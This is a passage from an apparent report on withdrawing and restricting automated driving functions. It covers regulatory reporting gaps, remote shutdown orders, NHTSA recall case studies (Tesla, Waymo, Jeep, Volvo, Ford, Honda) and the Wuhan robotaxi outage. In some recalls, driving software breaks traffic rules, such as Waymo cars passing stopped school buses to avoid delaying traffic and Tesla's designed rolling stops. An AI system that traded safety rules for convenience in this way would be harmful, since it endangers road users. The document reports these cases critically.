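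The rules are less developed on how quickly the company must withdraw the function and what should happen afterwards. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed explicitly linking monitoring results, corrective action and a review of the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Britain pointed out that the text does not cover reactivating a system after a fault has cleared. These gaps matter because a company can report a fault on time and still withdraw its cars badly or return them to service too early.

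### The stop that nobody has to report

Makers must report when a car needed to reach a mitigated risk condition, a stopped state, but failed to. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a limit to this duty that SAE International raised in a paper submitted in April 2026. If the car does reach that state, the maker need not report that it stopped in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define, or that it came into conflict with other traffic during the manoeuvre.

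SAE International wanted the guidance to match the regulation, so that makers would not face a reporting duty missing from the legal text. It was not campaigning to close this gap. The paper also predates the final text, and negotiators amended the fallback requirements before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. But Britain's October list of open questions still included what a maker must do after such a stop.

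Suppose a fleet needs to fall back 100 times in a month. Two cars fail to stop, 30 stop in a live traffic lane, and 68 reach a shoulder or car park. If nobody crashes, the authority might learn only of the two failures. The maker could reduce its reported failures by programming its cars to brake to a halt wherever they are, because a simple stop is less likely to fail than a drive to the shoulder, but this would put other drivers in more danger.

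A crash would still have to be reported if it met the separate thresholds for damage or injury. But one purpose of monitoring is to find dangerous patterns before anyone is hurt, and a car stopped in the fast lane is an obvious warning sign.

It would be hard to define an unsafe place, because the danger depends on the road and the traffic. A simpler rule would require makers to record the location, road type and duration of every such stop, and report the totals. Authorities could then judge the danger. Makers would object to the paperwork. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, already complains that the draft rules would duplicate American reporting duties. This objection is weaker for data that the car can record automatically.

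### From an order to a command

British officials have proposed clearer terms for actions taken from outside the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, remote termination disables the automated driving features until someone rescinds the instruction, and is separate from remote assistance and remote driving. The officials list remote termination as one reason a car might enter a mitigated risk condition, but note that the rules do not require a record of it. Without that record, an investigator might struggle to tell whether a car stopped because of a fault or because its maker disabled the automated driving.

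Suppose an authority orders a company to stop operating 1,000 robotaxis at 6 p.m., when 400 are carrying passengers. The company could withdraw the cars gradually and have them all in a depot by 7 p.m. It could also shut off all 1,000 driving systems at 6 p.m., leaving hundreds of cars stopped in evening traffic. The second response follows the order more literally but is usually more dangerous.

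A good order would therefore state when cars must stop starting new trips, whether they may finish current trips, and when the last car must be off the road. The command that carries out the order should take effect in a moving car only at the end of a safe manoeuvre.

Cars that rely on a human driver as backup also need a handover. In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the system keep safe control until the handover is complete and reduce its input gradually as the person takes over. If the person isn't ready in time, the system would abandon the handover and fall back to a mitigated risk condition. The proposals cover deactivation in general, but a command from a server should follow the same sequence, because the driver has even less reason to expect it than a takeover request prompted by something on the road.

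### How much should the authority decide?

Public authorities have good reasons to want strong powers. A company loses revenue and reputation when it withdraws its cars, so it may wait for more evidence than the public would want. It also suffers only part of the harm when a stopped car delays an ambulance, and it may not know which streets fire crews need. Because California can suspend a permit immediately, companies also have a reason to share bad news early, provided that the authority treats honest reports more leniently than concealment.

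The main argument for letting the operator choose the method is that the operator can see which cars are carrying passengers, which have a working fallback and which are in a tunnel, while an official usually can't. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that rules should set safety objectives and let makers choose how to meet them. It cites a draft requirement that a car remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise. On a remote American road, help may be a long way off, and the car might be safer a few metres away on the shoulder.

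The Alliance also asks for a practical way to change a system's permitted conditions without full recertification. The request is self-interested, but it would help safety if it made restrictions quick to impose. A company that has to repeat months of paperwork to stop its vehicles from driving at dusk may be tempted to let them continue. Widening the conditions again should require more evidence than restricting them, because it adds risk.

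The arguments are fairly easy to reconcile because they concern different decisions. An authority should be able to decide whether and by when a fleet must stop, without the company's consent. The operator should normally choose how each car gets off the road, following a plan that the authority has reviewed in advance. The European Commission's proposed recovery plan could serve this purpose if it covered recovery crews, lost radio connections and cars with passengers on board. The authority should also require a drill with part of the fleet, because a plan that works for ten cars may fail for a thousand.

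## Recall filings: driving functions rolled back, switched off or restricted

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the recall reports that manufacturers send it. The reports from Tesla and Waymo are the most useful here, because both companies can update their cars' software remotely and both have had to withdraw a driving function quickly.

### Tesla's false braking, October 2021

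Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released new software to owners with early access to Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system despite its name. According to Tesla's recall report 21V-846, complaints began the next morning that cars were giving false collision warnings and braking unnecessarily. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On cars that had, it disabled forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, restored the nearest available older version, or did both.

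By Sunday evening the engineers could reproduce the fault at will. They traced it to a loss of communication between two chips, which could occur after one of them had been in sleep mode while the parked car was monitoring for intruders or waiting for its owner to summon it. This made the neural networks run irregularly and sometimes assign other vehicles a negative velocity, roughly as if they were moving backwards, which caused the car to brake. Engineers tested a corrected version overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Installing it restored each car's warnings and automatic braking. On Tuesday Tesla classified the episode as a recall.

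False braking increased the risk of a Tesla being hit from behind, but the interim measure disabled automatic braking, which increased the risk of the car hitting the one in front. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the fault. Its chronology mentions no message telling owners that automatic braking was off, and the company planned to post the formal recall letters on 28 December, nine weeks after the fix.

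A rough calculation with invented crash rates suggests that disabling the function was reasonable, but not obviously so. If one car in a hundred would hit the vehicle ahead each year without automatic braking, and the function prevents half of those crashes, turning it off in all 11,728 affected cars for a day would lead to about 0.16 extra crashes. Tesla received 39 reports in all. If the fault had kept causing that many false brakings a day, disabling the function would have prevented more crashes than it caused if more than about one in 240 of them ended in a crash. That rate is plausible for hard braking on a motorway, but much less so for a brief touch of the brakes in town.

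Returning to the older version was probably the better measure wherever it was possible, since it should have removed the false braking and kept the real braking. Tesla did not report how many cars received each measure, so this can't be confirmed from the case. In principle, a narrower restriction could also have avoided the trigger: owners could have kept their cars from entering the sleep state. But Tesla didn't know the trigger until Sunday evening, and the fix came the next day.

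In the first version of its report, dated 29 October, Tesla listed 11,704 cars, all but 17 of which had the corrected software, and did not mention the 39 complaints. If Tesla had disabled automatic braking on any of those 17, those cars had been without it for about five days by then. In the final version, from December, Tesla listed 11,728 cars and said all of them had the corrected software by 12 November.

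Tesla's rollback is probably the best-documented one of a driving function, and it makes such faults look easier to repair than they usually are. Tesla attributed the fault to a broken connection between two chips, not to the trained models that depended on it. Engineers could reproduce the fault every time, so they could tell when they had fixed it. They rarely have such a clear test when a model misjudges certain scenes.

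### Rolling stops, Full Self-Driving and Autopilot

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their Full Self-Driving Beta software was designed to roll through junctions where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It did so only on slow roads and when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no resulting crashes, but American traffic law requires a full stop. After two meetings with NHTSA, the company agreed to switch the behaviour off with an over-the-air update.

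A rollback would have made little sense, because rolling stops had been in the software since October 2020 and the last version without them was more than a year old. The software also worked as its designers intended, so a test against their specification would have found no fault. The weakness was that the conditions for a rolling stop relied on the car's perception to establish that nobody was there. One reason for a full stop is to give a driver a second chance to notice a cyclist.

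The February 2023 recall covered far more cars, 362,758, and more kinds of faults. According to NHTSA, Full Self-Driving Beta could go straight from a turn-only lane, enter a junction on a yellow light without enough caution, or respond too little to a change in the speed limit. It could also pass a stop sign without stopping completely, a year after the rolling-stop recall. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but filed the recall.

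Until the corrected version was ready, Tesla stopped giving the software to owners who had signed up and were still waiting for it. Those who already had it could keep using it. Like halting a staged rollout, the pause protected the recalled cars that were still waiting for the software, but not those already running it. Switching the feature off in parked cars would have done little harm, because their drivers could have driven without it. Tesla could argue that a supervising driver would catch the errors, but leaving the feature on was safer only if supervised use, faults included, caused fewer crashes than ordinary driving. The public record of the recall contains no such comparison.

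In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autopilot, its more basic driver-assistance package. Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, did not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it, for example by not watching the road. Tesla kept the function on but added more prominent alerts, extra checks when a driver switched it on, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The suspension disables Autosteer only for those drivers, so it depends on the car's ability to detect inattention.

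NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether this remedy worked. It had identified at least 20 crashes involving cars with the update, and its early tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. An optional safeguard may not protect the drivers who most need it, even if every recalled car receives the update.

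### Waymo and the flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Transport Topics reports that this happened in San Antonio. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and still drove into it. The defect was therefore in the car's response to the water, not in its sensors or perception software. It affected 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems, all owned by Waymo.

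Waymo restricted the whole fleet on the same day, tightening its weather rules and changing the maps so that cars would avoid faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later its internal Safety Board decided on a recall. The filing describes only the new limits, with the final remedy still in development, although Electrek (2026) reported that an over-the-air software update handled the recall entirely. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA also treated the limits as an interim remedy and told Waymo to amend its report with a description of the final one.

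Weather and maps are only indirect signs of danger. A burst water main can flood a road under a clear sky, and a car would still respond to it as before. The rules will also keep cars off many wet roads that are passable. The restriction was still a good first-day measure, because Waymo could impose it without changing the driving software and the cars could keep operating elsewhere. In San Antonio, the company also paused its service. Electrek reported that service would resume after a review of the flood procedures.

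### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The second recall, 26E035, covers a similar number of systems (3,871), but it concerns a different fault and only fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway travel. It followed incidents in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's internal safety committee began reviewing these incidents on 20 April and restricted freeway driving. It lifted the restriction after Waymo improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

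On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The improvements after Phoenix had dealt with planned closures and missed signs, but these cars either failed to recognise the roadworks or recognised them and prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Waymo had lifted a restriction after correcting the causes it knew about, and a related failure appeared within a month. Makers should expect related failures after correcting trained software, because a few incidents rarely reveal all the ways a model can go wrong.

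The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo began releasing new software on 16 June, and every driverless car had it by 29 June. The software recognized roadworks better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed a car down if it might already be in roadworks. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car in that situation. Freeway service began to return on 25 June, 37 days after the May restriction.

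Waymo gave few details of the incidents. Its flood report said the car was empty, but it did not state whether the cars in the roadworks were carrying anyone. At least one carried a passenger, Elliot Slade, whom The Washington Times (2026) quotes as saying that his car "started freaking out" near the merge. Waymo also left the report form's field for the cause of the defect blank in both recalls. The phrase "and/or" in its description of the May events leaves open how many cars failed to recognise the roadworks and how many planned a path into them. Engineers elsewhere would need to know this, because the first is a perception error and the second a planning error.

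### Off the freeway again in November

The problem continued after the fix, and in November 2026 Waymo filed another recall, 26E086, because its cars could enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it. Rivers (2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet.

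California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had driven into roadworks, which it called an imminent hazard. The order was much narrower than the 2023 suspension of Cruise's permit, since Waymo could keep operating on other roads. Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide, and at the end of November it had no corrected software.

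The resemblance between the incidents is strong evidence that the June software was incomplete, but not that it was useless. The published count starts in October, so it omits the first three months after freeway service returned, and a larger fleet driving more freeway miles would encounter more closures. Without the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, nobody outside Waymo can work out whether the failure rate went up or down.

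The dates show how quickly one error can be repeated across a fleet. Waymo counted 24 incidents across the two freeway recalls, and at least 15 of them happened on three days (five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November). Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same row of cones, whereas one human driver entering a closed lane gives little reason to expect the next driver to follow. Waymo restricted freeway driving a day after the May incidents, which was quick for a recall. But closing that one stretch on the map after the first car's mistake might have prevented the other six incidents, if enough time passed between them. A robotaxi company could reasonably automate this step, so that any car that ends up among roadworks closes the stretch to the rest of the fleet until a person has looked at the images.

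Clustering also makes it harder to decide when to return to freeways. Eleven incidents in 40 days is one every 3.6 days. If incidents were independent, the whole fleet would have to drive on freeways as before for about 11 days without an incident before Waymo could be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen. A tenth of the fleet would need about 110 days. Because incidents come in groups, the true requirement is longer, and the number of different closures the cars had passed correctly would be a better measure. Waymo could collect much of this evidence with trained drivers in the cars before carrying passengers.

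On the same day as 26E086, Waymo filed a recall that needed no restriction. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions at a junction and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed. It would have been nearly impossible to keep the fleet away from every junction where an officer might direct traffic, because officers often step in without notice. A company can avoid freeway roadworks much more easily by keeping its cars off freeways.

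### Time to act and time to fix

The table separates the first measure that reduced the danger from the corrected software.

| Recall | What prompted action | First measure | Corrected software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla 21V-846 | Complaints on 24 October 2021 | Same day: braking function off, or older software | From 25 October |
| Waymo 26E026 | Flooded road on 20 April 2026 | Same day: limits by weather and map | Still in development in May |
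| Waymo 26E035 | Seven cars in roadworks on 18 May 2026 | Next day: freeway driving restricted | From 16 June |
| Waymo 26E086 | Incidents from 1 October 2026 | Mid-November: freeway driving withdrawn | Still in development at the end of November |

Both companies could act within a day, so the radio link did not delay them. In the last case, Waymo's delay was in deciding to act. It had eight incidents on record by 6 November and kept its cars on freeways until after California had intervened. Each incident may have looked minor by itself, and nobody was hurt. But a company that waits for a pattern needs to settle beforehand how many incidents make one, because each day without a collision can seem to justify waiting another.

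How long a fix took depended mainly on the kind of fault. Tesla repaired a connection overnight. Waymo had to change how its software weighs one danger against another, which took four weeks in the spring and evidently left some cases unsolved. A maker with a fault in trained behaviour should therefore choose an interim measure that it can keep in place for weeks. Leaving two million private owners without emergency braking for that long would be hard to defend, while a taxi service can avoid freeways, though its trips take longer.

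Who owns the cars affects almost every step of a recall. Waymo applied the flood limits to all its cars on one day and told NHTSA that it had no owners or dealers to notify, but it loses fares as a result. Tesla had to update cars that belonged to its customers, although it reached a far larger share of them than is usual in recalls that require a workshop visit. Tesla also had fewer options, because a company can keep its own taxis off wet roads, but an owner who has to get home in the rain will drive with or without assistance.

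Waymo's cars kept driving themselves wherever its restrictions did not apply, while Tesla removed a function on every kind of road. This was partly because Waymo could see from the first reports that the danger was on flooded roads or in freeway roadworks. The complaints to Tesla had no obvious location in common, because the fault depended on whether the car had been in sleep mode.

### Judging a remedy by what happens afterwards

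Waymo has also faced the question that NHTSA asked about Autopilot. In November 2025 it updated its cars because they could drive past stopped school buses. The old software could prioritize not holding up other vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. In that report, Waymo lists 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November and no collisions. A year later NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the update.

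This is weaker evidence than it appears. The 12 citations before the fix span 51 days, while the query came 357 days after it, a period seven times as long. If the fix had prevented 80 percent of the violations that would have occurred at the old rate, there would still have been about 17 afterwards, more than before the fix. Fleet growth would raise that number, and school holidays would lower it. Interpreting the 20 Autopilot crashes likewise requires the miles that drivers covered on Autosteer before and after the update.

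A remedy that reduces violations by 80 percent can still be inadequate. Children cross the road in front of stopped school buses, so a regulator may reasonably reject a car that sometimes fails to stop for the flashing lights, however much it has improved. The violation rate matters more for choosing the next step. If the update helped a great deal, Waymo should keep it rather than return to the older version, and restrict its cars near schools at bus times while it improves the software. If the update did nothing, engineers have probably misunderstood the cause.

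Near misses make these rates hard to estimate. A car that passes a bus is cited only if an officer or a camera catches it, and Tesla can count a false braking only if the owner complains. Waymo can search its own recordings, which should make its counts more complete, but it decides what to search for and what to include. In 26E035 it refers to "these and other events" without describing the others. The version that NHTSA received on 17 June only outlines the new software, and Waymo added the details on 2 July, after freeway service had begun to return.

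The filings don't include an estimate of what would have happened under a different decision. When Waymo left the freeways, some passengers presumably took the same trips on city streets, which have more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Others may have taken a taxi with a human driver or driven themselves. The workers in the closed lanes were almost certainly safer, but total injuries could have risen or fallen. Waymo could roughly estimate the effect by comparing crashes per trip before and during each withdrawal, including crashes on the slower routes. However, the routes and passengers would differ, and serious crashes are so rare that a 37-day withdrawal might include too few to compare.

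## Recalls in which software took away a function the driver needed

Tesla and Waymo withdrew driving functions to make their cars safer. In other recalls, the danger was that an update, a reset or a protective mode left drivers without engine power, brakes, steering assistance or a camera image. Most of these cases involve ordinary software, but they matter for AI components because a new perception model reaches a car by the same update path as other software, and its outputs take effect through the same steering and brake controllers.

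### Jeep: an update to the radio unit that cut the power

In October 2025 some Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids began to lose power on the road after an over-the-air update to their telematics unit, which connects the car to the manufacturer's servers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the updated unit could fail to communicate fully with the hybrid controller, and the controller could then reset. A reset while the car was moving could cut drive power without warning. One owner told The Drive that her car lost power before she could get out of her neighbourhood.

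The maker, FCA US, received its first reports on 10 October. It opened an investigation on 14 October, and NHTSA called the same day to report over 200 owner complaints. Canada's transport department had seven more. FCA US decided on 16 October that the cars had a safety defect, and recalled 24,238 of them the next day. It knew of no crashes or injuries, but this is weak evidence of safety after only five days of reports.

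By 15 October the company had 111 customer assistance records and 69 field reports, but no warranty claims. A maker that watched only its warranty data would have missed the fault. NHTSA alone received at least one complaint for every 121 cars, a very high rate for a few days, probably because drivers can't easily ignore a car that stops in traffic.

By the time it filed the recall, FCA US had changed a "backend policy" to prevent the power loss. If it worked, this was an excellent first measure, because owners did not have to visit a workshop. But the company did not explain what the policy change did, so outsiders can't judge whether it turned anything else off or how it reached cars without a signal.

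The backend setting did not count as the final remedy. In its *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), FCA US told dealers to stop selling the affected cars and reminded them that federal law requires the recall repair before delivery. It warned owners by letter that the car might lose power and that no remedy was available, but did not mention the setting. FCA US had described the setting in its public recall report, and WardsAuto reported it as a temporary fix. The recall summary *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update*, written after the letters were mailed on 20 November, still lists the final remedy as under development. The setting therefore had to protect the cars for at least a month.

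*Dealer Service Instructions for Safety Recall ZB7* (2023) covers an earlier recall of about 62,900 Wrangler hybrids whose engines could shut down because of how the cars' own diagnostics reacted to lost communication. That fault and the later one may have had different causes. Still, a car does not need its radio link to drive, and a hybrid controller should be able to keep working when the telematics unit stops sending messages or sends incomplete ones.

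### Volvo: a camera repair that could disable the brakes

Volvo's brake recall arose from a software upgrade meant to fix a camera fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-282* (2025), filed on 30 April, covers 413,151 Volvo cars whose rear-view camera image could fail to appear when the driver reversed. NHTSA later found that the over-the-air version of the upgrade had introduced a fault that could leave some hybrid and electric cars without brakes on a long descent.

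A software fault in Volvo plug-in hybrids and electric cars could leave the brake pedal with no effect after the car had coasted downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds without the driver touching the pedals. It occurred only with strong regenerative braking, in which the electric motor slows the car and recharges the battery. Volvo calls this setting B mode in its plug-in hybrids and One Pedal Drive in its electric cars. Volvo traced the fault to version 3.5.14 of the brake controller's software, released on 25 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025). In the amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), Volvo revised the minimum coasting time to 1 minute and 30 seconds and added that drivers would get no warning.

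A short test drive would not have revealed this fault. At 50 km/h a car covers almost 1.4 kilometres in 100 seconds, and few test tracks have a hill that long. Volvo received the first report 18 days after the release, when the 11,469 recalled cars had accumulated at most about 206,000 vehicle-days. At that rate, even a staged rollout with a first wave of 1,000 cars might have run for months without a report. Testing the brakes on a long descent before releasing new brake software would have been a better safeguard.

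Engineers reproduced the fault on 11 June, and Volvo sent owners a safety notice the next day. The company had three reports of related accidents, none with injuries. NHTSA's warning mentions one serious incident captured on video. Owners were to avoid B mode and One Pedal Drive until their cars had the corrected software. NHTSA added that Volvo had advised them not to drive at all.

Avoiding the two modes is a scope restriction that each driver has to apply manually. It is a small inconvenience, but someone who borrows the car may never hear of it. In principle, Volvo could also have reduced the danger by restoring the older brake software, because a missing camera image is far less dangerous than missing brakes. The older version would have had to work with everything else in the update, and Volvo's filings describe only a fix through newer software.

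The camera repair also had to be redone. Volvo began investigating new complaints about the camera in July 2025. It later replaced the original recall with a new one covering the same number of cars, including those it had already repaired, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2026). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V282* (2026) lists 381,641 cars as having received the first remedy by then.

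NHTSA had raised the camera problem with Volvo on 24 March 2025, and Volvo promised three days later to address it. Volvo released the faulty brake software within a month. A maker under pressure to fix a modest hazard can create a worse one, and the update is more likely to reach nearly every car because it is a recall. The dates illustrate this risk, though they don't prove that haste caused the fault.

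### Tesla: a blank camera image on older cars

In April 2026 a Tesla engineering car running software version 2026.8.6 was slow to show its rear-view image after waking. The image could stay blank for up to 11 seconds, which breaches a federal safety standard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), Tesla stopped the release the same day and began sending a corrected version the next day. It decided on a recall 16 days later.

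Stopping the release did not help the 218,868 cars that had already installed it. All of them used Tesla's third-generation driving computer, which the company stopped fitting in January 2024. Makers tend to know their newest cars best, so the first wave of an update needs to include many older cars.

By 1 May Tesla had found only 29 warranty claims and field reports that might be related, about one for every 7,500 recalled cars, although it estimated that all of them had the defect. It knew of no collisions. The corrected software arrived quickly, and a driver who sees a blank screen can look over a shoulder instead and never report the fault. Complaint numbers are therefore a poor guide to how far a mild fault has spread.

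When the fault is a missing function, the maker has to restore working software, old or new, or keep drivers out of situations where they would need that function. Switching the function off, as Tesla did with emergency braking in October 2021 for a different kind of fault, can't solve the problem.

### Ford: driver assistance that fails in heavy traffic

Ford's March 2026 recall involves the fault most similar to a failure in an AI component. The affected part is the image processing module, a computer that handles the rear-view camera and several driver-assistance functions in cars with five radar sensors. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165* (2026), the module can become overloaded when it tracks many moving vehicles and pedestrians, and then reset. The driver may lose the camera image, collision assistance and lane-keeping. After repeated resets over several trips,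 these functions may stay off. Ford did not state whether a trained model does the tracking, but a larger perception model could overload the same computer in a similar way.

The functions are most likely to fail on crowded streets, where drivers most need automatic braking. An engineer who tested the module in light traffic would find nothing wrong. Ford's road tests eventually reproduced the reset, but not consistently.

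The number of affected cars is less certain. Ford reported 339,619, while NHTSA (2026) gives 254,640 in its letter acknowledging the recall.

Ford had first reviewed the problem a year earlier, in April 2025, when it calculated 0.9 warranty claims per 1,000 Lincoln Aviators of that model year and concluded that the risk was not unreasonable. But most of the complaints came from chauffeur-driven cars and one trim level, and many were concentrated in certain cities. A fleet-wide average can hide a serious problem where the function is used most heavily. If, for example, chauffeur-driven cars made up 5 percent of the fleet and accounted for all the claims, their rate would be 18 per 1,000.

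After several meetings with NHTSA, Ford reopened the case in March 2026 and recalled the cars. It knew of no accidents. The remedy is new software that prevents the resets, which owners can get over the air or from a dealer.

### Honda: a protective mode that removes steering assistance

Honda's October 2026 recall involves a safeguard that responds too drastically to a software error. It covers 635,808 Honda Pilots and Acura MDXs and TLXs with electric power steering. According to CDG News' *Recall Tracker* (2026), the supplier's software divides by zero under certain driving conditions, and the supplier had set it to disable steering assistance when this happens. Warning lights come on, and the driver can still steer, but with more effort.

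Honda had received 146 warranty claims and one injury report over the steering fault. The first report came in November 2021, almost five years before Honda decided the fault was a safety defect, according to Daily Voice's *Dangerous Steering Problem Prompts Massive Recall Of 635K Hondas, Acuras* (2026). Honda's investigation found that the steering assistance can fail even when the car is travelling straight.

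Disabling the assistance is sensible if the motor might turn the wheels on its own. Suppose the motor malfunctions in ten cars, half of which would crash if the assistance stayed on, and that one in a hundred drivers crashes when the assistance disappears. Without the failsafe, there would be five crashes. With it, 156 cars would lose assistance, ten because of real faults and 146 because of false alarms, and about 1.6 would crash. The failsafe is worth having even with the false alarms, but eliminating them would reduce the total to 0.1. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that switches off a trained driving model.

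Software can sometimes handle a bad value without shutting down. Hyundai recalled 37,901 cars in November 2026 because corrupted data could deactivate their airbags. CDG News reports that the new software keeps the last valid data if a transfer is interrupted. This works well for stored settings that rarely change, but a steering motor could repeat its last command only very briefly, because the right amount of force changes as the car moves.

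In a smaller Honda recall, driver assistance could trigger such a safeguard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V582* (2025), 17,330 Acura RDXs had an incorrect value in their steering software. If the driver turned the wheel sharply in a bend while lane-keeping was active and the car was in Comfort mode, the steering system's output could exceed a safety threshold. The system could then wrongly detect a fault and turn off steering assistance during the turn.

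The lane-keeping function itself was not defective. But retraining a lane-keeping model could cause the same problem in a car with correct steering software, if the new model steers more forcefully than the old one. Testing the model on recorded camera images would not reveal this, because the failure occurs in the steering controller. The maker would need to test the complete car with a driver who sometimes steers against the system.

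### A warning does not make every loss safe

Drivers of the Jeeps and Volvos had no warning before they lost power or brakes. Ford and Honda recalled their cars even though those cars display warnings. A driver who sees a warning only at the moment of the loss learns what has happened but has no time to prepare.

These recalls are good evidence that makers and regulators treat a sudden loss of power, braking or steering assistance as a safety defect. They are weaker evidence about optional driver assistance. Ford's cars could also lose collision and lane-keeping assistance, but the only crash risk Ford described was from losing the rear-view image. Remotely disabling lane-keeping might therefore not create a defect in law, but the maker should still warn drivers before doing so.

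Permanently disabling a function can be a good remedy when drivers don't need it to drive. In October 2026, Ford recalled 36,994 Lincoln Navigators because a rear-seat control could move the front passenger seat unexpectedly. According to CDG News, dealers will disable the feature.

### Cars that go without the fix

An over-the-air fix protects only the cars that install it. On 15 July 2025, a month after the Volvo brake recall, about 1,000 of the 11,469 cars still had the faulty software. Volvo only began sending the formal recall letters that day, and some owners of these cars may have missed the earlier safety notice. The number fell to 375 in the October report and 82 in the April 2026 report, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V392* (2026).

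Fixes that require a workshop visit usually take longer. Jeep Grand Cherokee hybrids, which could also lose drive power, were recalled for a software fix available only from dealers, according to autosofttoday's *Loss of Drive Power*. Six months after the first letters to owners, about a quarter of the cars had still not been repaired, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V576* (2026).

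| Recall | How owners get the fix | Share of cars fixed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla rear camera | Over the air | Over 99.9% | May 2026, within six weeks of the fix |
| Volvo brakes | Over the air or at a dealer | About 91% | July 2025, a month after the recall |
| Volvo brakes | Over the air or at a dealer | 99.3% | April 2026 report |
| Jeep Grand Cherokee hybrid | At a dealer | 74% | April 2026 report |

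The recalls differ in urgency and in the kinds of owners involved, so the table can't isolate the effect of the delivery method. Tesla's result does show that a maker can reach almost every car within weeks, but the few cars it misses still matter when the fault can disable the brakes.

Some owners must accept the maker's terms before they can receive updates over the air. General Motors recalled 67,380 electric Cadillacs and Chevrolets in October 2026 because their brakes could briefly fail at low speed. It had found 24 related complaints, 20 of them involving minor accidents. CDG News reports that only owners who have accepted the company's terms can get the fix over the air, while the rest must visit a dealer. An owner who declined those terms over privacy, for example, may not have realised that this would delay a brake repair. Makers could avoid this by separating consent to safety updates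 from consent to data collection and other connected services.

A backend setting like Jeep's could protect owners who have not installed an update. If Volvo's cars allowed it, the company could have blocked B mode and One Pedal Drive remotely the next time each car was parked. Drivers would have had to use the brake pedal more on long descents, so they would have needed a clear message before setting off.

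## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in traffic

A software or connection fault can leave a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane, as has happened to cars from Baidu, Waymo and Cruise. None of these companies was carrying out a safety shutdown, but the incidents are the best available evidence of how a shutdown might affect a city.

### Wuhan: a hundred cars stop in one evening

On the evening of 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of driverless taxis stuck in the middle of the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic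 in Wuhan* (2026), so about one in ten stopped. Without knowing how many were on the road at the time, outsiders can't tell whether the fault hit every active car or only some.

Lu Guanggu was a passenger in a robotaxi that stopped abruptly on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after about 30 minutes the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours, according to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

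Another passenger pressed the emergency button after ten minutes, reached a person within seconds and got out safely, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Yet another said that the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). One would expect such uneven service if too few staff were answering the help line.

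The police reported no injuries, though this was probably partly luck, since videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stationary taxis. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), written 100 days later, describes several such collisions, in which drivers could not swerve in time.

### Was a lost connection to blame?

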